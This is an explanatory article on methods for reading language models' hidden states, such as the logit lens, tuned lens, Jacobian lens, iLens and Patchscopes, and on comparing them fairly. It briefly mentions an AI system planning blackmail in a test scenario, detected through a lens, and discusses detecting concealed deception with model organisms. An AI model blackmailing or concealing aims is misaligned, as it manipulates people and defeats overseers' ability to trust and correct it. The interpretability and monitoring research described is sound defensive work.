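# Methods for reading language models' hidden states, and how rarely they are compared

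## What it means to read a hidden state

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make the prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers. The list of numbers it computes at one stage, for one piece of the text, is called an activation, or hidden state. Anyone with a copy of the model can print its activations, but people can't tell what an activation represents by looking at its several thousand numbers.

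Since 2020, researchers have published many readout methods, which are procedures for turning activations into words. Some, called lenses, produce a ranked list of words. Others, called verbalizers, use a language model to write a phrase or a few sentences about the activation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and much of the interest in it comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists detecting deception that does not show in a model's output among the tasks that most need such methods.

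Papers that introduce a readout method usually include evidence that it works. Finding out whether one method works better than another is harder, partly because "works" has several meanings here.

### One question, followed through a model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". To answer, the model must work out that the animal is a spider and then that a spider has eight legs. "Spider" is an intermediate concept, a step between the prompt and the answer that appears in neither. The model doesn't need to write this step down. An open model from the Qwen family answered the spider question correctly without first producing any reasoning text, in a test on the *Jacobian Lens* page of Neuronpedia,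 a site that hosts interpretability tools.

The computation starts by cutting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward part processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

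$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $f_\ell$ is what the feed-forward part adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, as does *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).) The running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. For most readout methods, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

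After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. For the spider prompt, "8" gets the highest probability.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, argues that the spider must be represented somewhere in the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another only through that stream, so if one layer identifies the animal and a later layer looks up how many legs it has, the stream must carry the identification in between. This argument assumes that the model takes two steps. The model could instead have gone straight from "spins webs" to "eight" by association, in which case the stream might not represent the spider at all.

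A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), ran a close variant of the prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", through Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, and read its activations with two lenses. The logit lens, the first widely used readout, applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. In the lower layers it gave fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. "Spiders" appeared in its list at layer 21 and was at the top from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

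### Three questions a readout may answer

A reader of activations may want to know what the model will output next, what information an activation contains, or what the model is using to reach its answer. A readout can do well on one of these and badly on another. "Spiders" at layer 23 is a poor forecast, since the model is not about to write "the animal that spins webs has Spiders", but it looks like a very good account of what the model has computed so far.

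What the model will say next is the easiest to check, because the model's own output is the ground truth, the known correct answer against which researchers score a method. By that standard, "eight" at layer 29 is a success and "Spiders" is an error. The tuned lens learns, for each layer, the map that best predicts the model's final output. On a two-step prompt with the intermediate concept Mars and the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens read "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. Someone who saw only the top word at each of those layers would predict the answer correctly but never learn that Mars was an intermediate step.

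Researchers most often use a probe to find out what information an activation contains. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. If it can tell spider prompts from ant prompts that were not in its training data, something in the activations distinguishes the two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It does not require choosing a property in advance, but someone then has to work out what each feature stands for.

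Containing information is a weak property, because activations contain so much of it. Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation from the spider prompt as being about spiders. If the activation preserves the wording of the prompt, the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, can reconstruct "the animal that spins webs" and infer "spider" on its own. Its description would be just as true if the model under study had never made that inference. This is text inversion, in which the verbalizer answers by reconstructing the input and reveals nothing further about the model's state.

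Evidence supports this worry. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model only the input text, without activations, and the model matched or beat the verbalizers on tasks that earlier work had used to test them. In a second experiment, answers based on text reconstructed from a single activation matched Patchscopes, an early verbalizer, on half of its tasks. The text-only model is a baseline, a simpler alternative that a method ought to beat before anyone credits it with an insight. Without that baseline, the verbalizers' scores on those tasks would have looked like success at reading hidden states.

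Finding out what a model is using requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change an activation and observe whether the output changes as predicted. In the common version that Rai and colleagues describe, researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, then run it again on one of them after replacing an activation with one from the other. For the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues made a narrower change. They swapped the activation's component along the J-lens direction for "spider" with its component along the direction for "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", which is hard to explain if the model had gone directly from webs to eight.

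They repeated the swap on 50 two-step prompts. The model gave the answer that fit the new intermediate concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the answer directly. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", both should take effect at the same depth. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts the difference in depth as good evidence against that explanation, but adds that in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts.

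A concept can also be present in a hidden state, and be read correctly, without affecting the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, set four kinds of task, and each time swapped the language's J-lens direction for another language's. For the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the J-lens's top words in all four tasks, but swapping in French changed the answers in only two. The model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were much the same for seven other passages.

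Other work finds the same gap with probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. A probe could read the count accurately from some final-layer activations, but changing them did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing some activations flipped the answer, but a probe could recover little from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. The features that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used, and inspecting the probe's weights could not show which features the model used.

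Failed interventions are harder to interpret. On Sonnet 4.5, the swap did not produce the predicted answer in 30% of the two-step prompts, but the model may still have used the intermediate concept in some of those cases. The J-lens direction may be a bad approximation for some words. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model can hold the same information in more than one place, so removing one copy can leave its behaviour unchanged.

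### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In the spider example, everyone knows in advance what a good method should find, but usually nobody knows the answer to a question such as whether a model is concealing an aim. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden property, so that they can check a method's findings. But *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* warns that such training tends to disturb a model's internals, for instance by making the model represent the narrow subject of its training all the time. This presumably makes the property easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

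A head-to-head comparison tests several methods against some ground truth, using the same model, activations, task and scoring metric. Changing any one of these four can change which method does best.

Some methods transfer between models better than others, so the choice of model affects how they compare. The logit lens was introduced on GPT-2. Rai and colleagues report that on BLOOM, the logit lens's top word in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. Outperforming it on BLOOM is therefore a weak test of a new lens.

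Results from a single method also depend on the layer and token position it reads. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each step of a multi-step question became readable in the model GPT-J. For two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable on average at layer 4.4 from the last token of the question's subject, and at layer 7.8 from the last token of the whole question. Two papers that read at different positions could therefore correctly report different layers for the same step.

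Choosing a layer for the comparison is difficult because a layer that suits one method may not suit another. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used the layer two-thirds of the way through each network and fixed that choice before running its experiments, which at least rules out picking the layer with the best results afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues, in their tests of intermediate concepts, instead counted a success if the right word appeared at any layer. This avoids judging a lens at its worst layer, but it probably also favours a lens whose list of words changes from layer to layer over one that repeats the same words, because the first gets more guesses.

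Methods cannot always be compared on equal training data, because the logit lens uses none. The J-lens needs ordinary text, by default a thousand passages of 128 tokens, although ten passages were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in its creators' tests. Many verbalizers need a large collection of activations paired with questions and answers, and Barez and colleagues note that a verbalizer trained on a small or narrow collection can memorise surface patterns. Where two methods do learn from data, they should learn from the same data, because otherwise the test may measure differences in the data rather than in the methods. *U-Space* does this when it compares the J-lens with another lens fitted on an identical corpus.

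Tuning effort is the hardest condition for readers to check. People who invent a method spend months adjusting it and may run the older method once, on its default settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether probes built on SAE features beat ordinary probes, and found no improvement across more than 100 datasets. Earlier work had reported an advantage, and so did the study's own first analyses until they included proper baselines. Outside interpretability, *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) studied networks that simulate physical systems and found that unequal tuning could change the apparent gap between models by orders of magnitude. Repeating a test with different random seeds also helps, since a lead smaller than the variation between runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

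The right score also depends on which of the three questions is being asked. Gurnee and colleagues scored three lenses on how closely they matched the model's eventual output, and the tuned lens came first and the J-lens last. The ranking reversed when they scored the lenses on intermediate concepts using pass@k, the share of cases in which the correct concept is among a readout's top k tokens. Both rankings are correct, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers interested in the other question. The same researchers built the J-lens and chose the prompts, all of which had intermediate concepts that fit in a single token. The J-lens did much worse when they tested concepts longer than one token, producing at best "phot" for "photosynthesis".

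A verbalizer could write out "photosynthesis" in full, but there is no obvious way to score a sentence with pass@k. To compare a verbalizer with a lens, a person or another language model must judge whether a paragraph and a list of word fragments name the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong too. Shared benchmarks settle some of these choices about scoring for everyone who uses them.

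## Methods that produce a ranked list of words

Sorting the scores that the unembedding gives at a model's last layer already produces a ranked list of words, with the likeliest next token first. A lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer. The unembedding only fits the last layer, though, so most lenses correct the activation first:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

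Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ stand in for all the layers after $\ell$. Most new lenses since 2020 have been new ways of choosing $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

### Applying the last step early

The logit lens makes no correction, so $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. The name comes from "logits", the scores before softmax. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers gave nonsense, or words that were at least the right part of speech, and the guesses improved from there. After the words "model with 175", the lens gave "million"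 for a while and then settled on a comma. (The correct token was "billion".)

A model could rotate its activations at every layer without losing information, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense at every layer except the last. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why models mostly don't do this. Layers only add to the residual stream, so its coordinates tend to stay the same unless changing them helps the model. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

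Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wrote down exactly what the logit lens leaves out. The final state is the current activation plus whatever the remaining layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. That is a reasonable guess near the end of the model, where few terms remain, and a worse one further back.

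A toy model with two-number activations and a three-word vocabulary shows what can go wrong. Ignore normalisation, and take the activation $(2, 1)$. Each word has a row of two weights in the unembedding, and its score is the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second number. Now suppose that the later layers swap the two numbers, so that whatever this layer stores in the first place ends up in the second. The matrix that makes the swap is

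$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | Unembedding row | Score by the logit lens | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| been | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| spider | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| eight | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The logit lens ranks "been" first, with a probability of about 71%. After the correction, "spider" ranks first, with about 58%. The activation is the same in both columns, so a reader who trusted the logit lens would wrongly conclude that this layer had nothing to do with spiders.

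Belrose and colleagues found evidence of this kind of mismatch in real models. The more layers separate two activations, the less alike their statistics are, which they call representational drift. A few coordinates can also start to take very large values at one layer and distort the lens's output from there on. They also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens whatever the text. They measured this bias with KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions were 4 to 5 bits from the model's own, whereas the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, are only 0.0068 bits apart. Nostalgebraist had already tried to fix the lens for the GPT-Neo models in 2021 by running the model's last layer before unembedding, which helped only partly.

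A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't encode it, even when the coordinates match. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text containing "when people say plasma" and, later, "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the logit lens showed the word only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have carried some record of "plasma" in a form the unembedding did not decode.

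### Comparing an activation with the input vocabulary

The embedding lens uses the table in which the model looks up the tokens of its prompt. As Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, describe it, the method ranks each token $v$ by the cosine similarity between the activation and the token's input vector $e_v$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{h_\ell \cdot e_v}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert\,\lVert e_v \rVert}$$

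Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. A lens that ranks words by the cosine similarity between their input embeddings and a hidden state needs no fitting and takes about as much compute as the logit lens, but its scores are not probabilities. It assumes that a middle layer still uses the first layer's coordinates, whereas the logit lens assumes that it already uses the last layer's. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so there the two lenses differ mainly in how they handle vector length.

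Comparing activations with the model's input vectors makes sense when the question is which word the model has just read. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) artificially split ordinary words into several tokens and tested whether the activation at the last token matched the input vector of the whole word. The match was best in the middle layers, both with cosine similarity and with a logit lens adapted to the input table. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take in images. In these models, an image encoder produces vectors that correspond to no word, and the unembedding can't show whether their meaning came from the encoder or was added later by the language model. Comparing the vectors with the input vocabulary before the language model processes them avoids that confusion.

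### Learning the correction from the model's own predictions

The tuned lens was Belrose and colleagues' repair for both drift and bias. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_\ell$, which converts that layer's coordinates into the final layer's, and a vector $b_\ell$, which replaces the average of the contributions that the logit lens sets to zero:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

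Training starts with no correction, so at first the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. The model runs on ordinary text, and training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities at each position. The model's own weights stay frozen. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens in total.

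The method trains its map to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that really came next. A map trained on the real next word might learn facts about language that the model doesn't know, and a reader would then credit the model with them. The method also keeps the original unembedding. Learning a new one for every layer would mean fitting a table with a row for each of 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, and when this was tried, training took longer and often gave worse predictions.

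A learned map usually also worked on layers near the one it was trained for, though somewhat less well. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA 13B further. On one of two test sets, they did as well as maps trained directly on Vicuna.

All of this training targets the next token, but an activation may also hold information about later ones. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". They trained a linear map from the activation at "in" to the model's final-layer state one position later, at "New", where the unembedding should give "York". The method needs a separate map for each layer and each distance ahead, and they trained each map on 100,000 tokens.

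Pal and colleagues also tried moving the activation into an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about" and letting the model continue from there, much as Patchscopes does. This worked better when they replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained for the purpose. At its best layer, this version predicted the token after next correctly in 48% of test cases. Some of these tokens are easy to guess without the activation, as "York" is after "New", but a simple table of which token usually follows which got less than half as many right. The tests included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the 48% figure probably overstates how well the method would do on arbitrary text.

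### Measuring what a small change would do

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. They measured how the model's final states respond when an activation changes slightly, rather than training a map to make predictions.

Suppose an activation has $d$ numbers. Nudging one of them changes all $d$ numbers of the final state a little, and the Jacobian is the $d \times d$ table of those responses, one entry for each pair. Attention carries information forward, so a nudge at position $t$ affects the final state at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The J-lens averages over all of these, and over many texts:

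$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In the general formula at the start of this section, $M_\ell$ is $J_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ is zero. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when an activation points a certain way and how the model uses the activation in that particular text. Averaging across texts keeps mostly the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may output at some point but not immediately. After the name "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear within a few sentences.

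Fitting a lens takes most of the computation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each text requires one forward pass and $d$ backward passes, since each backward pass yields one row of the table. The same backward pass yields that row for every layer, so fitting a lens for all layers takes little more computation than fitting one for the earliest layer. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer measured the fitting time on GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 numbers per activation. Fitting on 100 texts took about 40 minutes on one L4 graphics processor, and at that rate 1,000 texts would take more than six hours. Users of some open models can skip this step because Neuronpedia distributes lenses that it has already fitted.

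A fitted lens takes little compute to use. On GPT-2 medium, the extra matrix multiplication added only about 2% to the arithmetic of the logit lens, most of which is the unembedding. Scoring the full vocabulary at one layer took 17% as much arithmetic as the model uses to process a token. Someone who only wants to watch for certain words can avoid most of that by computing one direction per word in advance. Watching 1,000 words at five layers then takes less than 2% as much arithmetic as the model uses per token.

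Those directions, the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, are also what Gurnee and colleagues used to change activations, as when they swapped "spider" for "ant". With $v_s$ and $v_a$ as the directions for the two words and $V$ as the matrix that has them as columns, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The first step finds how much of each direction the activation contains, using the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$, which gives the best fit when the directions overlap. The second step swaps the two amounts with $\sigma$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

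The published formula leaves some choices open. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their activations are atypical. If the texts are equally long, summing should make little difference, because it then only multiplies an average over all pairs of positions by a constant, which the normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They report fairly similar results across the variants they tried.

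In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens produces lists that are mostly noise. It approximates all the remaining layers with one matrix, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found on Qwen3-8B that the error grows with the number of layers approximated. On GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the unmodified matrix $J_\ell$ predicted the next token worse than the logit lens did, partly because it gave too much weight to punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved the predictions at every layer. This mixes in some of the logit lens, so the improvement may well have come from making the J-lens less distinctive. The test did not measure intermediate concepts.

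Several people have tried to improve the average itself. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total response, and that keeping only the strongest 10% to 20% of pairs brought up intermediate concepts more often. The R-lens, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes, changes the rules for passing derivatives backwards through the layers. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey does this too, and also sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the eight with weights:

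$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J++-lens procedure picks the weights that best bring out known intermediate steps on a set of labelled questions. The J-lens needs no labels, so comparing the two on similar questions would favour the J++-lens.

### Why a regression tends to skip to the answer

The tuned lens and the J-lens both use one matrix per layer, but on the prompt with the hidden step Mars, the tuned lens produced "red" without first producing "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which they call correlational rather than causal.

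Fitting the tuned lens is a form of regression that predicts the model's probable output from its activation. If "spider" is active in a question about legs, the output will probably be "eight", so the best predictor maps "spider" to "eight". Because the regression has learned what the later layers usually do with "spider", the lens gives "eight" even at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved the number of legs.

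The derivative shows which words would become more likely if the activation contained very slightly more "spider". This change is normally too small to switch a later computation on or off. The lookup that maps "spider" to "eight" therefore works as before, and most of what reaches the output is a little more "spider".

For example, suppose the amount of "spider" in an activation, $x$, is 0 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half. The later layers pass $x$ on unchanged as the final score for "spider". They also contain a lookup that adds 3 to the score for "eight" whenever $x$ is above 0.5.

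A regression compares the two groups of texts. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the score for "spider" rises by 1 and the score for "eight" rises by 3, so the regression gives "eight" as the top word for a spider text. The derivative measures the effect of a small change in $x$. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.01 but doesn't change the score for "eight", because the lookup is already on. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 has the same effect, because the lookup stays off. The average derivative is therefore 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", which makes "spider" the top word.

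This depends on where the activations lie. Yan and colleagues show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average derivative is exactly the slope that a least-squares regression would find:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ is the function that the remaining layers compute, and the result follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity in statistics. If we replace the two groups in the example with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread (0.5 and 0.5), and treat the lookup as a very steep ramp instead of a jump, some texts sit right at the threshold, where a tiny nudge switches the lookup on. Those few texts have very large derivatives, which raise the average for "eight" to about 2.4. The regression slope is also about 2.4, and both methods put "eight" first.

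A derivative can also skip to the answer. This doesn't happen when most activations are far from the thresholds where later computations switch on, which is plausible for a concept that is either clearly present or clearly absent. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two methods can differ, but the argument doesn't guarantee a difference in the useful direction for every concept.

Besides using a regression rather than a derivative, the tuned lens has a different target from the J-lens. It predicts the next token, while the J-lens counts effects on all later positions. This difference would remain even if activations were perfectly Gaussian, so the tuned lens would still be unlikely to show "basketball" at Michael Jordan's name.

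Gurnee and colleagues examined a tuned lens and found that, in the first third of the model, its matrix was nearly the identity. When they removed the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, the lens's output became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came almost entirely from raising the scores of tokens that are likely in general, whatever the activation.

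### Words longer than one token

All of these lenses rank tokens, so a word made of several tokens can appear only in pieces, as "photosynthesis" did. When an AI system was planning blackmail in a test scenario, the J-lens's top entries included "black" and "ext". Extending the J-lens's derivative to whole words is awkward because the probability of a word's second token depends on the model having already produced the first.

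The template lens, an extension that Gurnee and colleagues describe in the same paper, avoids derivatives. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. They ran the model under study on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. This gives each word $w$ an average activation $\mu_w$, from which they computed a direction, the template:

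$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Subtracting $\mu$, the average over all the words, removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma$ gives less weight to directions in which activations already vary a lot. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable. The lens scores a word by how far the activation points along the word's template.

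With this lens, "blackmail" appeared as a whole word. Templates also allowed some new interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, did not work.

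Stein's lemma gives a reason to expect templates to resemble J-lens directions, but only if activations are Gaussian. Otherwise, a template is a kind of regression that picks out whatever distinguishes the moments when the model is about to say a given word. As expected from the argument above, the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. Each word's template takes a few hundred forward passes, so the full list takes millions. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and a small set of words kept appearing in lists where they were irrelevant until the researchers removed them from the vocabulary.

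### Running the remaining layers on one activation

Every correction described so far replaces the remaining layers with a matrix or a direction. iLens, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues published in November 2026, runs the layers themselves and requires no fitting. They objected to the tuned lens and the J-lens partly because both depend on the texts used to fit them, so two research groups with different texts get different lenses for the same model.

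Simply running the rest of the model would not do, because attention would bring in information from other positions and the output would just be the model's ordinary prediction. iLens therefore blocks attention to every position except the one under study. With only one position left to attend to, the attention weight on it is exactly 1. Starting from $v_\ell = h_\ell$, each remaining layer $k$ then computes

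$$u_k = v_{k-1} + w_k\,\text{Attn}_k^{\text{self}}\big(\text{norm}(v_{k-1})\big)$$
$$v_k = u_k + w_k\,\text{MLP}_k\big(\text{norm}(u_k)\big)$$

where MLP is the feed-forward part of the layer. After the last layer, the usual normalisation and unembedding give the ranked list. The prompt can still affect the list, but only through what the chosen activation already contains.

The weights $w_k$ reduce the influence of late layers, which tend to turn everything into a prediction of the next token. They stay at 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then fall steadily to 0.01, so a layer at 90% depth gets about half the full weight. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried other schedules and found none that was best on every task.

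iLens is close to a version of the J-lens that Gurnee and colleagues tested, in which they counted only the effect on the current position and shut off attention to other positions. That version approximates this isolated route with a matrix, while iLens follows it through the real layers. By the same token, iLens leaves out the effects on later positions that the full J-lens includes. It also costs more per reading. At a quarter of the way through the model, each activation has to pass through the remaining three quarters of the layers, where a fitted lens needs one matrix multiplication.

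Changing an activation works differently too. The method computes the gradient $g$ of a word's log-odds, which is the direction in which the word's score rises fastest, and moves the activation along it:

$$h' = h + \frac{S^* - S(h)}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,g$$

Here $S(h)$ is the word's current log-odds, $S^*$ is the desired value and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To replace one word with another, the researchers push the old word towards a probability of 1%, then the new one towards 99%. They put the edited activation back into the ordinary model, with attention restored, and see what the model outputs.

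iLens's lists are harder to interpret than the formula suggests. The layers weren't trained with all other positions blocked, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate activations may not resemble normal ones. The feed-forward parts, where models do much of their fact lookup, also still run. In the spider example, running the later layers on $x = 1$ would add 3 to "eight" and put it ahead of "spider", unless the lookup happened late enough for the weights to suppress it. A word on the list may therefore be one that the later layers worked out from the activation during the reading, rather than one that the activation already represented.

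## Methods that produce sentences

Like iLens, verbalizers run a language model on an activation, but they put new text around it, usually an instruction or a question, and the model answers in ordinary sentences. This avoids the trouble most lenses have with words of several tokens. But a language model can write a fluent sentence about any activation, even one it can't interpret.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. A verbalizer given an activation from this sentence might write only that an awards ceremony took place, which is true but vague, or it might invent a different host. It could also name Reiner even if the activation preserved only the ceremony's name and the year, because it could supply his name from its training data. This error is hard to notice because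 the answer is correct. Which of these errors a verbalizer tends to make depends a lot on whether and how it was trained for the task.

### Putting an activation into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used language models without further training. They ran a model on the text they wanted to study, the source prompt, and saved one activation. Then they ran it on an unrelated text, the target prompt, which contained a placeholder such as "x". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replaced the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the model continue.

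One target prompt listed three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended in "x", so that the model would follow the pattern and describe whatever "x" stood for. In a test on the chat model Vicuna 13B, the activations came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". For layers 1 and 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". For layer 5, it described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and for layer 6, it described Diana herself. The last token belongs to "Wales", so the model seems to bring in the words before it gradually, over several layers.

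A source activation $h_i^\ell$ has four settings: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the model $M$ and the layer $\ell$. The target side has five: the target prompt $T$, the position $i^*$, the model $M^*$, the layer $\ell^*$, and a function $f$ that may transform the activation on the way. The whole method is then one replacement:

$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\,\ell}_{i}\big)$$

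The logit lens is the case where $f$ changes nothing, $M^*$ is the same model, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. After the activation is inserted there, only the usual normalisation and unembedding remain, so attention can't bring in information from the target prompt and the prompt's content has no effect.

| Method | Target prompt | Function $f$ | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | makes no difference | none | last |
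| Tuned lens | makes no difference | learned matrix and vector | last |
| Token identity | repeated tokens ("a → a; b → b; x") | none | same as source |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | none | any |
| Entity description | names with descriptions, then "x" | none | same as source |

The same notation also describes later lenses, though not always completely. For the J-lens, $f$ multiplies by $J_\ell$ and the target layer is the last one. iLens amounts to using a target prompt with a single position, but the notation cannot express the weights iLens puts on late layers.

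The target model can also be different from the source model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and generally got better descriptions of names. This didn't help with the Pythia models, because the smaller one already gave better descriptions than the larger one.

When the replacement is made at an early or middle layer, the layers below still hold the placeholder, and words that the model generates later can attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this problem placeholder contamination. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's descriptions went from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels to the person over the first six layers. From layer 7 on, the model wrote things like "x is a placeholder".

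The other problem, which iLens shares, is that the second run can add information. Given the prompt "The largest city in x" and an activation from "United States", the model may answer "New York City" by looking up the city during the second run, even if the source activation identified only the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that their method shows that the model's remaining computation can get a fact out of the activation, not that the activation stores it.

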